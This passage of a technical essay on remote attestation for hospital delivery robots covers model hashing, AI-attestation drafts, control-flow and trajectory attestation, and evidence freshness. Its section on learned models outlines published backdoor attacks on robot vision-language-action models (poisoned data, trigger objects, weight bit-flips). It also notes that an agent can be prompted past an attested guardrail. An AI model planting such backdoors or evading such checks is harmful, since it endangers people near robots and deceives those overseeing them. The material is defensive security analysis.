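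This approach requires trusting more code. The operating system still had to attest to the virtual machine and its standard libraries by hash, because an attacker who replaced a library could weaken the checks. The prototype had no trusted hardware, so its chain of certificates began at the operating system. On the delivery robot, a signed statement that the speed limit is at most 1 m/s would depend on the code that reads the limit, the code that enforces it, and everything beneath them. On the autonomy computer, that includes the whole Linux kernel. On the safety controller, it might be a few thousand lines, which is another reason to have that controller produce the statement.

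Most ROS 2 control software runs as native machine code, which Haldar and colleagues considered too low-level for their kind of analysis. But the messages between ROS 2 nodes are structured, so a checker could watch speed commands without understanding the planner. Letting the lift company load its own checker into a moving robot would be hard to defend, but the maker could ship one that accepts limits as data.

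In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, suggested having a trusted third party examine a configuration and certify its properties. A test house could certify that a given set of hashes keeps the robot below 1 m/s, and another company's replacement software could earn the same certificate, which would ease the problem of makers locking out repairs. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that determining the properties of a real configuration is difficult, if not impossible, and that even the parties who wanted guarantees could not yet specify them formally. A speed limit is much easier to specify and check than a property such as "safe to share a lift with a patient".

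Imamura's proposal reduces the reliance on a human certifier by having protected hardware run the examination. Both the build and the audit take place inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement of what ran there. For the robot's motion-control program, the procedure would be:

1. The TEE builds the program from its source and signs a report containing the source's hash *s*, the hash of the build settings *c* and the hash *m* of the finished program.
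2. The TEE runs an agreed audit tool on the same source and signs a report containing *s*, *c*, the audit settings and the verdict.
3. The robot attests that it is running a program with hash *m*.
4. The verifier checks that *m* matches the build report and that both reports contain the same *s* and *c*.

The lift company then knows, without seeing the code, that the running program came from source code that received this verdict. It has to trust the build and audit tools, whose hashes need to match those of published software. The maker could also run twenty audits and show only the favourable one, so Imamura recommends that the relying party specify the audit settings in advance. The verdict also depends on what the tool can detect. The prototype ran Bandit, a scanner for common security mistakes in Python code, which would not notice a missing speed limit.

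Attested audits can also take settings files and model weights as input. But checking directly that a single number is within range takes less work and is easier to explain. The audits seem more useful for closed code that rarely changes, such as the program that enforces a limit.

### Learned models and their weights

Some robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into movement. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. A hash of the weights can show that a robot has version 12, but not that version 12 is safe. If the developer withdraws that version, the hospital can use the hashes to find every robot that has it.

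Attestation can confirm that a robot is running the official model without revealing that the model has a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, then does what the attacker trained it to do. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that alters only 1% of the training data and aims to take over a whole sequence of movements while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. The attackers first freeze the model and use it to adjust a three-dimensional object's texture, position and size until it works well as a trigger. If a developer unknowingly trains on such data, it will sign the backdoored model as its official release, and every robot that loads it will pass attestation.

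The trigger can be an ordinary object. *FlowHijack* (2026) suggests an upside-down cup in a kitchen or an open drawer at a desk, and demonstrates its attack on a real Franka robot arm as well as in simulation. Another attack, BackdoorVLA in *AttackVLA* (2025), needs both an object and a phrase in the instruction, and also ran on physical robots. *StepTrigger* (2026), which studies legged robots whose backdoor depends on their contact state, notes that backdoors can survive standard validation because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

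*FlipVLA* (2026) installs an object-triggered backdoor without access to training, by flipping a limited number of bits in the weights of a finished model. The model's behaviour is largely preserved when the trigger is absent. A hash taken at loading exposes flips in the stored file, but if the bits are flipped in memory afterwards, the evidence still contains the hash of the clean file. A weight hash therefore detects a swapped or edited file, but not poisoned training or later changes in memory.

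A model's hash in the evidence also doesn't prove that the model is controlling the robot, because the robot may store three models and load one, or a loader may hash one file and run another. A measured loader should therefore hash the weights as it copies them into working memory and record the result before the model starts. A model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each is 14 gigabytes, which takes 14 seconds to hash at a gigabyte per second. A robot can do this while charging but not while waiting at a lift, so it would send the lift the hash recorded at loading with a fresh signature.

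Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the verifier's side of this with an emulated TPM. One register held a digest that stood in for the model. When Sokolov substituted a different digest, the quote's signature was still valid, but the check reported a mismatch because the register no longer matched its reference value. The check also caught a replayed quote and a forged record of the outcome. The experiment shows that the protocol works, though Sokolov neither hashed a real model nor used a hardware TPM. Many deployments don't yet measure their models.

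### Drafts for attesting AI models

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes standard claims for a model's hash, its architecture, its training data, the policy on its inputs and the functions it may perform. A robot with separate models for speech and navigation could report each one as its own submodule. The profile calls for rejecting the whole device if one submodule fails, unless the deployment's policy allows otherwise. A hospital would want that exception so that an outdated speech model doesn't stop a robot from delivering a blood sample.

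The profile suits software agents and telephone networks better than robots. Messous calls the claims a minimal set. The general list has eleven, and none covers speed, force, calibration or control mode. Some of the eleven, such as a measure of how well training protected people's privacy, would be useless at a lift. The February 2026 version was due to expire in August.

Sharif's draft *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026) proposes a chain of signed evidence from training data to each output. The chain includes quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits so that a model fits a smaller computer. That step matters for robots because the quantized weights no longer match the developer's original hash. Tsyrulnikov's draft *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (2026) defines a signed receipt that ties a model's identity to hashes of its input and output. The receipt is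 evidence, so a verifier still has to appraise the machine that produced it.

The IETF's list of RATS documents for late November 2026 includes two more drafts, *Attestation of AI Inference Model Admission and Runtime Binding Using RATS* and *Evidence for AI Inference Execution and Result Binding Using RATS*. Judging by their titles, the first covers which model a machine loads and the second covers which run produced a result. Neither was a working-group document, so a robot maker that adopts any of these formats now should expect to change it.

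Signed receipts for single results could help investigators find out which model chose a movement before an accident. Signing one for every movement may be impractical, since a model that issues ten commands a second would produce 36,000 receipts an hour.

### Attesting the limiter around the model

A robot can also prove that a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, actions or answers, runs between the model and the motors. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built this kind of proof for software agents in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They put an open-source guardrail inside a TEE, ran the developer's private agent behind it, and had the hardware sign each answer together with the guardrail's hash. Verification failed in all 210 trials in which they altered the guardrail's code, the signed document or the answer.

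The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not that its decisions were correct. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a content filter caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A developer can also study the open-source guardrail and train or prompt the agent to get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the attestation as proof of safety.

For a robot, the natural guardrail is a limiter that passes on the lower of the model's requested speed and the permitted speed. It doesn't need a learned model to judge content, so its error rate can be far lower than a filter's. Generating a separate proof for each command would be too slow, because one proof took about 98 milliseconds and a motion controller may send a command every 20 milliseconds. The robot could instead attest the limiter at startup and authenticate the commands that follow.

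The limiter works only if the model cannot bypass it, so the evidence should include the access policy. If the model's program can publish directly to the topic that drives the wheels, a matching hash for the limiter does not show that the robot will stay within its speed limit. A backdoored model could still take medicines to the wrong ward within that limit, so the limiter reduces the need to trust the model but does not eliminate it.

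### Who is driving

The lift company may treat a remotely driven robot differently from an autonomous one. A remote driver could have a narrow camera view, and a delayed connection could keep the robot moving briefly after the driver presses stop. The hospital may also want to forbid remote driving near patients' beds.

The software can be identical whether the robot is operating autonomously or under remote control, so a hash can't distinguish the two modes. The component that chooses which commands reach the motors has to report the mode. If the autonomy computer makes that choice, malware there can report "autonomous" while a stranger drives. The motion controller could report the mode more reliably if the remote station and the planner signed their commands with different keys, because it could then verify the source of each command it accepted.

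The mode can change a second after the robot signs the evidence, so the robot should have to report any switch during a lift ride, or the safety controller should refuse to switch until the ride ends. With either measure, the lift company still won't know whether the remote driver is competent, and it will know who is at the station only if the station identifies its user.

### Where the robot is

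Location could help with the relay problem at the lift, where a doctored robot forwards questions to a clean one on another floor. *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) puts location and software state under one TPM signature. The robot hashes the position data, an identifier for the position sensor, the verifier's nonce, the time and the digest of the reporting program, and the TPM signs the result along with its registers. An attacker can't combine Monday's position with Tuesday's software report, because changing either one invalidates the signature.

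Signing a position does not make it true, because a TPM will seal spoofed data just as it seals real data. One proposed set of trust levels starts with a single unauthenticated satellite fix. The highest level combines authenticated satellite signals, an independent location report from a mobile network and checks for sudden jumps. Little of this helps inside a hospital, where satellite signals are weak and a mobile network may not be able to tell the second floor from the fourth. The delivery robot most likely works out its position from its laser scanner and a stored map, and a compromised autonomy computer could falsify that position.

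The lift still needs its own radio or camera check at the doors. The robot's claim is more useful for catching honest mistakes, such as a robot loading the map for the wrong building.

*Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026) covers what the verifier then passes on. Relying parties seldom need coordinates, so the draft has claims for country, city, floor and room, and for being near another known object. A lift, for example, needs to know that a robot is on floor 2 near lift 3, which reveals less than a record of its exact positions. The draft also has claims for cabinet and rack numbers, which reflect its origin in data centres. Its results can stay valid for anything from seconds, for a satellite fix on a phone, to months, for a human audit of a data centre. A robot's result should be near the short end of that range.

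The draft by Krishnan and colleagues also lets a device use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it is inside an approved zone without revealing its coordinates. This has little value for a robot that never leaves the hospital, but it is useful for a pavement robot, whose exact stops would reveal customers' addresses. The program that encodes the zone has to be correct, because an error in the boundary could let a device outside the approved zone produce a valid proof. Both this draft and Richardson's had become working-group documents by mid-November 2026, so standards for location evidence are further along than any of the AI model formats.

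### A short list or a long one

Update history shows why it is attractive to include more in the evidence. If someone installs altered software on Tuesday and restores the official release on Wednesday, every current hash matches on Thursday. A history could expose the change if the robot kept it in a chained log. Krishnan and colleagues describe such a chain for past evidence. As in a TPM register, the evidence from each check extends one running hash. A verifier that stores the latest value can detect a missing or altered entry, but the chain would not record software that ran only between two checks.

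The general argument for including many claims in the evidence is that nobody can collect a missing one after an accident. Different relying parties also need different claims, and a verifier can ignore those it doesn't use. If the robot reports only hashes, the verifier will miss the problem in the speed example.

Every mandatory claim needs a reference value, someone to maintain it, and a rule for what happens when it is late. A long list of them reveals more about the hospital and the robot's weaknesses. It would also exclude simple robots, such as a cart that follows a line on the floor and has no learned model to hash. Lists also tend to grow. On the IETF RATS mailing list, in *what/where to work o geographic/positional remote attestation*, one participant suggested adding claims about energy source, cooling and waste management to the location results.

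The mandatory set for the lift should be small, limited to facts that could change the decision to open the doors:

- the firmware hashes of the parts that the robot needs in order to stop
- the debug state of those parts
- the speed and force limits in force, with the calibration values they depend on
- the control mode

Evidence about model weights, application packages, access policies and update history would be optional at the lift, though the hospital could require it for its own doors. It can be optional only if the limits come from a computer that the autonomy computer cannot overrule. On a robot with no independent safety controller, the planner, the model and the access policy all affect whether the robot stops, so evidence about them would have to be mandatory too.

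The robot can keep the longer list for investigators without sending it to the lift. It stores the full list and includes only a hash of it in the signed evidence. The EAT format already has a structure for hashes of claims held elsewhere. After an accident, investigators request the list and check it against the hash that the verifier received at the time, so the owner can't change the list undetected. The robot should add a long random number to the list before hashing it, because otherwise anyone who knew most of the list could guess a hidden setting by trying every value. The owner can still delete the list, so the hospital's contract with the lift company should require someone else to hold a second copy.

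## Proving what the software did after it started

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed UniBLEed, an attack on the Unitree G1 humanoid. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) described how an attacker within Bluetooth range could use it to gain full control of the robot. The robot's Bluetooth service ran with full administrator rights and accepted messages from devices that had never paired with it. An overlong message overwrote data next to the memory reserved for it. According to *CVE-2026-76640* (INCIBE, 2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, that data included the address of a function that the service would later call. The service then ran the attacker's command with the same administrator rights.

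Laflamme warned that an intruder could tamper with the perception and movement software of Unitree's G1, swap its learned models or switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kilograms. A compromised G1 could also attack other robots nearby, although Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room. Unitree has fixed a related flaw in its cloud service, which gave out a robot's key without checking who owned the robot. At disclosure, The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware release that fixed the robot itself (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). After an earlier takeover flaw in Unitree's robots, one researcher advised owners to turn Bluetooth off (IEEE RAS, *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*).

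Suppose the delivery robot had the same flaw, along with measured boot and a TPM. The kernel would hash the Bluetooth service's file when the service started, but the attack doesn't change that file. Hashing the service's instructions again in memory would miss the attack, which alters an address that the program stores as data. The attacker's command can also use tools that the maker shipped, whose hashes are already on the approved list. The IMA log would show something new only if the attacker ran a new program or replaced a file that the rules cover. A restart clears the altered memory, so the next quote would be accurate and show no sign of the attack, but the flaw would remain.

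Runtime attestation is meant to provide evidence of what the software did while it was running. Most of the research concerns the order in which a program executes its instructions.

### The path through a program

A basic block is a run of instructions that a program executes either completely or not at all. A control-flow graph contains all of a program's blocks and the permitted jumps between them. An execution path is one route through the graph. *ScaRR* (2018), a runtime attestation system for complex programs, uses these definitions to explain how an attacker can make a program take a path that isn't in its graph.

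Part of the delivery robot's control program might have four blocks:

- A reads the requested speed *v* and the limit *L*, and compares them.
- B sets *v* to *L*.
- C sends *v* to the motors.
- D unlocks the medicine drawer. Another part of the program uses it at the pharmacy.

The program goes from block A to block C if the requested speed is within the limit, and from A to B to C if it isn't. An attacker who overwrites a stored address can make the program jump from A to D, the block that opens the drawer, while the robot is in a corridor. All four blocks are the maker's own code, so their hashes match, but the program's control-flow graph contains no jump from A to D.

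Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code so a verifier can check it. *C-FLAT* (2016), an early system tested on an open-source syringe pump, condenses the path into a fingerprint. In simplified form, the robot starts with h₀ = 0 and computes hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ bᵢ) each time it enters a block of code bᵢ, much as a TPM extends a register. The path A, B, C gives H(H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ B) ‖ C). The verifier has the fingerprints of both legal paths and rejects any other.

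Loops make this harder. If the program repeats the speed check 1,000 times, it can take either path each time, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ legal paths, too many to list their fingerprints. C-FLAT therefore handles loops separately. Other systems log individual jumps, and the verifier follows the log through the graph, checking one jump at a time. That works for any number of repetitions, but the log keeps growing while the program runs.

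Both methods still need an ordinary hash of the code. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) points out that two programs with different instructions can follow the same control flow but behave differently. If someone rewrote block B to set *v* to 3, the path would still look correct.

Control-flow attestation of the Bluetooth service could have recorded the corrupted call on the G1. The verifier would have recognised the call as wrong only if its control-flow graph listed the functions that each particular call may reach, because a cruder graph might accept a jump to the start of any function in the program. In another step of the same attack, one of Unitree's own setup scripts copied text from the attacker into a settings file. The script did what its author had written, so a record of its path would have looked normal.

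### Legal paths with corrupted data

An attacker can also change the data without changing the program's path. If malware changes the speed limit *L* in memory from 1 to 3, a request for 2.5 metres per second passes the comparison, and the program goes from A to C as it should. The fingerprint is legal, but the robot moves at two and a half times its original limit.

Data-flow checks address this. In one version, extra code saves a protected second copy of *L* whenever the program legitimately changes it, then compares the two copies before each use. If malware overwrites the ordinary copy, the two won't match. The check does not help if the program itself accepts a bad value, such as one from a forged settings message, because both copies then contain that value. A range check on the recorded value would catch that case.

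Each of these records and comparisons takes time. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) measured control-flow attestation on standard benchmark programs and found that the overhead depends on how many jump destinations the system has to log. Interpreters and search programs, such as the Python interpreter and the chess engine Stockfish, log destinations frequently, while numerical programs spend most of their time in loops that log few. On a robot, attestation would probably slow the route planner and any nodes written in Python more than it would slow image processing.

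A 20% slowdown makes a server more expensive to run, but it can make a robot's control loop miss its deadline. A motion controller that must send a command every 20 milliseconds and normally needs 15 will start missing commands if attestation adds more than 5 milliseconds.

### A flight recorder for a whole mission

Early runtime attestation systems mostly checked one command at a time, such as a server's request that a pump inject a dose. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARI*, argue that this does not suit a machine that works alone for long periods. A drone may accept a new waypoint in a few function calls, but malicious data in that waypoint may not take effect until much later in the flight. They define a property called real-time mission execution integrity, which a system has if its control flow, data flow and timing all stay within what its designers expected throughout the mission.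 They compare the idea to an aircraft's flight recorder.

Timing belongs in the definition because correct commands sent at the wrong moments can destabilise a machine. In one of their tests, an attacker jams three of every four satellite-positioning messages to a drone. When a message is missing, the task that processes it finishes early, so the navigation task after it starts early too. The navigation task then alternates between early and normal starts, which makes the control commands irregular even though the program has run only legitimate code.

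Recording every control-flow event was far too slow for ArduCopter, a widely used open-source drone autopilot. In a test flight, it produced more than 3.1 million events per second, or about 7,750 per turn of its fastest loop, which runs 400 times a second. Existing methods, applied directly, added 522.11% to the running time, so a task that had taken 1 millisecond would take more than 6. The drone could not have flown, because the loop has only 2.5 milliseconds per turn.

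ARI reduces the work by dividing the program into compartments, each with its own code and data. The developer marks some compartments as critical, such as the controller that keeps the drone level.

1. Inside a critical compartment, it records every branch decision as a single bit, the destination of every indirect jump (a jump to an address that the program looks up while running), and a running hash of the return addresses.
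2. Inside the other compartments, it records nothing. It does record each move from one compartment to another, with the time of entry to and exit from critical ones.
3. Extra instructions confine each compartment's jumps and memory accesses to its permitted areas, so a hijacked video routine cannot quietly rewrite the flight controller's data.
4. A separate task signs the records in batches inside a trusted execution environment and stores them.
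5. The verifier replays the critical code with the recorded decisions, recomputes the hash of the return addresses and checks the values of critical variables. It also estimates how long each block took from the recorded times.

Recording part of a program is useful only if the program is split into isolated compartments. Without isolation, an attacker could take over the unrecorded video routine and use it to release a delivery drone's package in mid-flight. Isolation forces the attacker to cross into the compartment that controls the release, and the log records that crossing. The same isolation protects the log in the program's own memory, which avoids a slow switch into protected mode for every event.

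Wang and colleagues tested five programs with four policies each. A policy sets the compartments and which of them are critical.

| Program | Examples of critical parts | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| ArduCopter (drone) | Fail-safe, attitude control | 6.7% to 17.2% |
| ArduRover (ground vehicle) | Fail-safe, crash check | 9.5% to 15.4% |
| Syringe pump, on a Raspberry Pi | Injection, command handling | 2.8% to 9.2% |
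| Syringe pump, on a microcontroller | Injection, command handling | 6.1% to 15.8% |
| House alarm | Input and output, commands | Under 0.1% |
| Oxygen concentrator | Valve control, gas separation | 1.9% to 4.1% |

The 10.7% figure quoted for ArduCopter comes from the policy that groups code by the device it operates, with attitude control as the critical part. It isn't directly comparable to 522.11%, because the slow method recorded the whole autopilot and ARI left most of it unrecorded. The comparison still shows that a drone can fly while recording its attitude-control code.

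On a real quadcopter, 22 tasks slowed by between 4% and 30% under the most demanding of the four policies, and none exceeded its time limit. However, the comparison used each task's average time, so an occasional overrun would not have shown up. The syringe pump and the oxygen concentrator must meet every deadline, so the analysis for them used worst-case times. Both systems could still schedule all their work. Processor use rose from 14.5% to 16.0% on the pump and from 27.0% to 32.5% on the concentrator.

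One hour of running ArduCopter produced up to 0.65 gigabytes of log as evidence, compared with 1.16 gigabytes for a complete record. Checking an hour's log took up to 10.4 minutes on a workstation. At that rate, checking the log of a two-minute trip to the lift would take about 20 seconds, which is too long for most lift calls but acceptable for an investigation or an overnight check.

### Three attacks, and what ARI would miss

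Wang and colleagues simulated a jamming attack by changing a variable in the autopilot. ARI's records revealed the attack through the irregular starts of the navigation task. ARI increased running time by 7.4%.

In the second attack, a message set one of the drone's control parameters to 500 without hijacking the program. The autopilot should have refused that value, and the drone crashed when it turned. ARI had recorded the parameter's value and the call that changed it, so the verifier could trace the crash back to the message.

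The third attack used a malformed waypoint to overflow a buffer and switch off the motors in flight. ARI recorded an illegal jump from the code that reads waypoints to the code that disarms the motors. The researchers had planted this flaw themselves, so the test shows that the mechanism works on a known target.

Choosing the policy takes skill. Wang and colleagues asked 21 developers, all of whom they already knew, to choose policies that would detect the three kinds of attack. On the first attempt, 93.7% of the policies worked. The built-in policies they chose slowed the program by 41.6% on average, and the developers cut this to 10.6% after about seven more minutes of adjustment. Unlike a robot maker, the developers knew which attacks to expect. A hijack that stays inside an unrecorded compartment would leave no trace beyond its crossings.

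ARI also cannot confirm an attack on the sensors. If someone shines a laser into the delivery robot's scanner and creates a false wall, the software correctly processes a false reading. At most, the verifier might notice odd values or timing. The method needs the program's source code, which rules out most motor drives bought from other companies unless the supplier cooperates. Adding the recording code changes the program, so a certified machine may need to be recertified.

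ARI's guarantees depend on privileged software that protects its recording code. An attacker with administrator rights over the whole Linux system, as in the attack on the G1, may be able to disable that protection. ARI could record the hijack if it covered the Bluetooth service, but records made after the takeover would be hard to trust. On the delivery robot, the motion controller is a better place for ARI than the autonomy computer, because the controller's program is smaller and the Bluetooth service runs elsewhere.

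### Checks that act during the mission

Remote verification can detect a hijack too late to prevent a crash, and systems that only enforce rules on board have added too much overhead for real-time control. *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, moving part of the checking onto the machine.

ARTO splits a program's path into segments and checks them on the device. It caches the results by hash, so a segment repeated on each pass of a control loop does not need a full check every time. The on-device check uses only part of a jump's context. For example, a function used by both the planner and the drawer lock can legally return to either, but when the planner calls it, it should return only to the planner. Catching every such error requires the history of earlier calls, and ARTO leaves the complete check to the remote verifier.

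For data, ARTO adds a check on the address the program reads from as well as on the value it gets. Comparing two copies of *L* catches a changed limit, but it may not catch an attacker who leaves *L* alone and makes the program read another variable that happens to contain 3. Checking the address covers that case.

Zhao and colleagues tested ARTO on autopilots for robotic vehicles, where it stopped both control-flow and data-only attacks and stayed within real-time limits. Operations ran faster under ARTO than under the earlier attestation and enforcement methods they compared it with.

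A robot that detects an attack on board also needs a way to respond. Most software protection ends the program, which can be worse than the attack if the program is keeping a drone in the air. *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Li, Wang and Zhang, proposes a system called Gecko that tries to recover from the attack instead. Responding is easier for a delivery robot, because its safety controller can stop the wheels while the motion controller restarts. The robot should still avoid stopping in a lift doorway if it can do so safely. An attacker who can trigger the alarm at will can also keep the robot stationary all day.

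### Evidence about movement

The lift company wants to know that the robot moved as it should, not which blocks and jumps its software executed. For industrial arms, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TAT*, define a property closer to what the company wants to know. An arm has trajectory integrity if its motion conforms to the intended path.

Control-flow evidence can miss a bad trajectory because the same code runs whether the target position is right or 5 centimetres too far to the left. TAT represents the intended task as a Timed Motion Event Graph and compares it with recorded events and joint measurements. For an arm that packs vials in the hospital pharmacy, the events might be "start moving to the shelf", "reach the shelf", "close the gripper" and "reach the tray", with an allowed time between each pair. The arm would fail the check if it closed its gripper two seconds early or reached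 the tray by moving through the space where a pharmacist stands.

Yao and colleagues built a hardware and software prototype on an open-source arm and ran real task programs. It added at most 2.30% to memory use and 0.14% to running time. They also changed motion-related parameters, and the altered trajectories showed up in the evidence. The overhead is probably so low because an arm begins and ends only a few movements in the time that an autopilot takes millions of branches. The overhead figures for TAT and ARI come from different machines and different kinds of program, so they do not show that TAT is a hundred times more efficient.

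Any check on movement has to allow some tolerance, because joints never reach exactly the same angle twice. An attacker who learns that the verifier accepts errors of up to 5 millimetres can move the arm 4 millimetres off target. That could ruin a machined part, though it would pose little danger to someone standing nearby.

The joint measurements must also be genuine. If malware in the motor drives reports the intended angles while the arm goes elsewhere, the evidence describes a movement that never happened. A camera that the robot doesn't control provides an independent check. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) uses vision to detect attacks on industrial arms, with a small production line of five Yaskawa arms as its testbed. In the hospital, a camera above the lift could measure how fast the delivery robot approaches, regardless of its wheel sensor readings. This would be surveillance rather than attestation,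 but it would catch speed errors caused by a wrong wheel radius as well as those caused by malware.

### Hiding the check in the movement

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) direct many industrial arms. These rugged computers run factory processes and typically have no hardware for attestation. *PAtt* (Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues, 2019) encodes the attestation evidence in the arm's movements.

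The controller computes an integrity measurement over its software and data, and the result determines which of several harmless sequences the arm's operations follow. The verifier has the correct measurement, so it can work out the expected sequence and compare it with the one in the sensor traces. Altering the control program changes the measurement, so the arm performs its operations in a different sequence.

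Suppose an arm can put four vials into a tray in any order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so malware that guesses has a 1 in 24 chance of being right. Over five trays with a new order each time, the chance is 1 in 24⁵, or about one in 8 million. If a task had only one sensible order, malware could guess it every time, so the order would provide no evidence.

On a real PLC that controlled a robot arm, PAtt detected manipulated control logic and false sensor readings with 97% accuracy against the attacks tested. That figure combines missed attacks and false alarms. If all the errors were false alarms, a robot checked 50 times a day would fail one or two checks a day while working normally. Malware that kept a clean copy of the original program might also compute the right order from the copy, if it had enough memory and time.

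Encoding evidence in a robot's movements suits old machines that nobody will refit with security chips. A new hospital delivery robot can sign its evidence instead, and patients would not welcome one that swerved to send data.

### Proving that one function ran

Sometimes a verifier needs evidence about one action. The hospital might want proof that the robot tested its brakes this morning, and that the reported stopping distance came from the test. A proof of execution shows that the expected code ran and produced a particular output. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* cites APEX, a design that provides such proofs for small embedded processors. For the brake test, the exchange would be:

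1. The verifier sends a nonce and names the test function.
2. The robot runs the function from its first instruction to its last, while protected hardware watches for interference with its code, data or output.
3. A protected routine authenticates the nonce, the function's code, the measured distance and a flag that says whether the run was clean.

If malware writes "0.3 metres" into the result without running the test, the flag is wrong and the proof fails. The proof does not show that the function's logic is sound. Wang and colleagues note that proofs of execution cannot detect control-flow hijacking, so a flaw inside the test function could still let an attacker make it produce a false result.

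Interrupts are a problem here, as they are for VRASED. An interrupt handler could change the function's variables partway through, so a simple design rejects any interrupted run. Under that design, allowing interrupts during the brake test would make every proof fail, but blocking them would mean moving the robot without responding to its wheel sensors.

A design for real-time systems therefore has to let urgent tasks pause the function without interfering with it. When a wheel sensor needs attention, protected software saves the function's registers and locks its memory, lets the urgent task run, then restores the registers and continues. If no other task has changed anything that belongs to the function, the proof remains valid and shows that the function ran correctly with pauses. A millisecond's pause doesn't matter in a brake test, but a distance reading can be out of date by the time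 the function finishes, so the evidence should include the time of the measurement as well as the time of the signature. An attacker who floods the processor with urgent work can still prevent the proof from being completed, but the verifier will see that it is missing.

### Models with no single correct movement

These methods all compare what the software did with something a developer specified beforehand, such as a graph, a path, a range of timings or an order of operations. A learned model that turns camera images into movement comes with no such specification. If a visitor leaves a chair in the corridor, the robot may pass it on the left one day and on the right the next, and both are acceptable.

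Control-flow attestation would add little overhead for such a model, but it would also reveal little. A neural network multiplies nearly the same matrices in the same order whatever the camera shows, so an image that leads the robot around a child and one that leads it into the child produce nearly the same path through the code, with the difference in the data. Keeping a second copy of every weight to protect it is hardly practical when there are billions, but a robot could rehash parts of the model between journeys to check for changes in memory.

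A verifier could instead replay the model, as ARI's verifier replays critical code. The robot would record its camera images, instructions, random numbers and chosen movements. The verifier would then run the same weights on the same inputs and compare the resulting movements with the recorded ones. Graphics processors can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the verifier would have to allow small differences. The recordings would also be large, since one uncompressed colour camera at 640 by 480 pixels and ten images a second produces about 33 gigabytes an hour.

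Sampling would reduce the work of replay. The robot signs a hash of every step as it happens and stores the images, and afterwards the verifier asks for a random 1% of the steps. If malware replaced the model's output for *k* steps, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is about 95% for 30 seconds of interference, or 300 steps, but 1% for a single altered command, which can be enough to make the robot hit somebody. Replay also cannot detect a backdoor, because a poisoned model gives the same harmful answer both times.

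For robot arms, a more promising approach is to separate choosing a movement from carrying it out. Some models plan a second or more ahead, and a conventional program can check that plan before the arm moves. *LARC* (2026) does this by calculating a region that must contain each part of the arm throughout an interval of time, then testing whether that region clears nearby objects. The usual check tests only a series of points along the plan, so it can miss an elbow that hits a shelf between two points. LARC starts with the whole movement as one interval and divides only the intervals where the result is inconclusive. If an interval is still inconclusive at the smallest permitted size, LARC does not certify the plan.

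The checker could sign a hash of each plan it accepts, and a system like TAT could then confirm that the joints followed that plan. The reference path would change with each plan, and the verifier would need to trust the checker but not the model. However, LARC's proof covers only static obstacles, so it would not cover a nurse reaching for a tray. Some models also issue one small correction at a time, which leaves the checker with almost no plan to examine.

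For wheeled robots, the simplest option is to attest bounds on behaviour. Hasan and Mohan (2019) placed checks on control signals inside a trusted execution environment, so that compromised software could not send dangerous signals to the actuators unchecked, and demonstrated this on a robotic vehicle. The same component could keep a signed record of the robot's highest measured speed, its closest approach to a person and the number of commands refused since the last check. The lift company could learn more about a learned model from a few such numbers than from a complete log of its branches.

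A sudden rise in refused commands would be a useful warning even if the robot had stayed within every limit. It might mean an attack, a bad update or a ward more cluttered than those in the model's training data, and the maker would have to look at the stored images to tell which. A delivery to the wrong ward would not raise the number of refusals, so the hospital would still need its own delivery records to catch that error.

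## When evidence ages: deadlines, lost connections and robots checking each other

All the evidence described so far starts to go out of date as soon as the robot signs it, so a verifier has to set a maximum age for the evidence it accepts. If the robot is moving, the verifier also has to reach its decision in time for the robot to use it.

### Nonces, timestamps and epoch markers

In RFC 9334, the IETF describes three ways to judge the age of evidence.

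A nonce requires no clock on the robot. It does require a round trip for every check, and the verifier has to remember each nonce until the answer arrives. It also dates the signature rather than the facts. At noon the robot can sign a fresh nonce together with a hash that its kernel took at seven in the morning. To correct for this, the robot can report how long before signing it took the measurement. The verifier then calculates:

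age of the measurement ≤ (time since it sent the nonce) + (time between measuring and signing)

The first term comes from the verifier's clock and the second from the robot's, so the two clocks do not need to be synchronized. The verifier must still trust the robot's clock to measure a duration.

With a timestamp, the robot signs the current time along with the evidence. A robot in a basement without Wi-Fi can therefore sign now and deliver the evidence later. But many protected areas in processors have no clock and must get the time from the ordinary operating system. Malware could set that clock forward to 15:00, have the protected area sign evidence about software that is still clean, then alter the software and present the evidence at 15:00. The robot therefore needs a clock that its ordinary software cannot change. It could compare that clock with the verifier's during a nonce exchange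 on the charger and rely on timestamps for the rest of the day. A clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is off by less than two seconds after 24 hours.

The last method uses a value that everybody shares for a while. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) calls the service that distributes these values the Epoch Bell. Suppose a hospital's bell sends out a new value every 30 seconds. The robot includes the latest value in its signed evidence, and a lift that has received the same value knows roughly how old the evidence is. One value serves every robot and lift in the building, so nobody has to keep track of separate nonces. Because a new value may reach the robot and the lift at different times, the lift should also accept the previous one or two.

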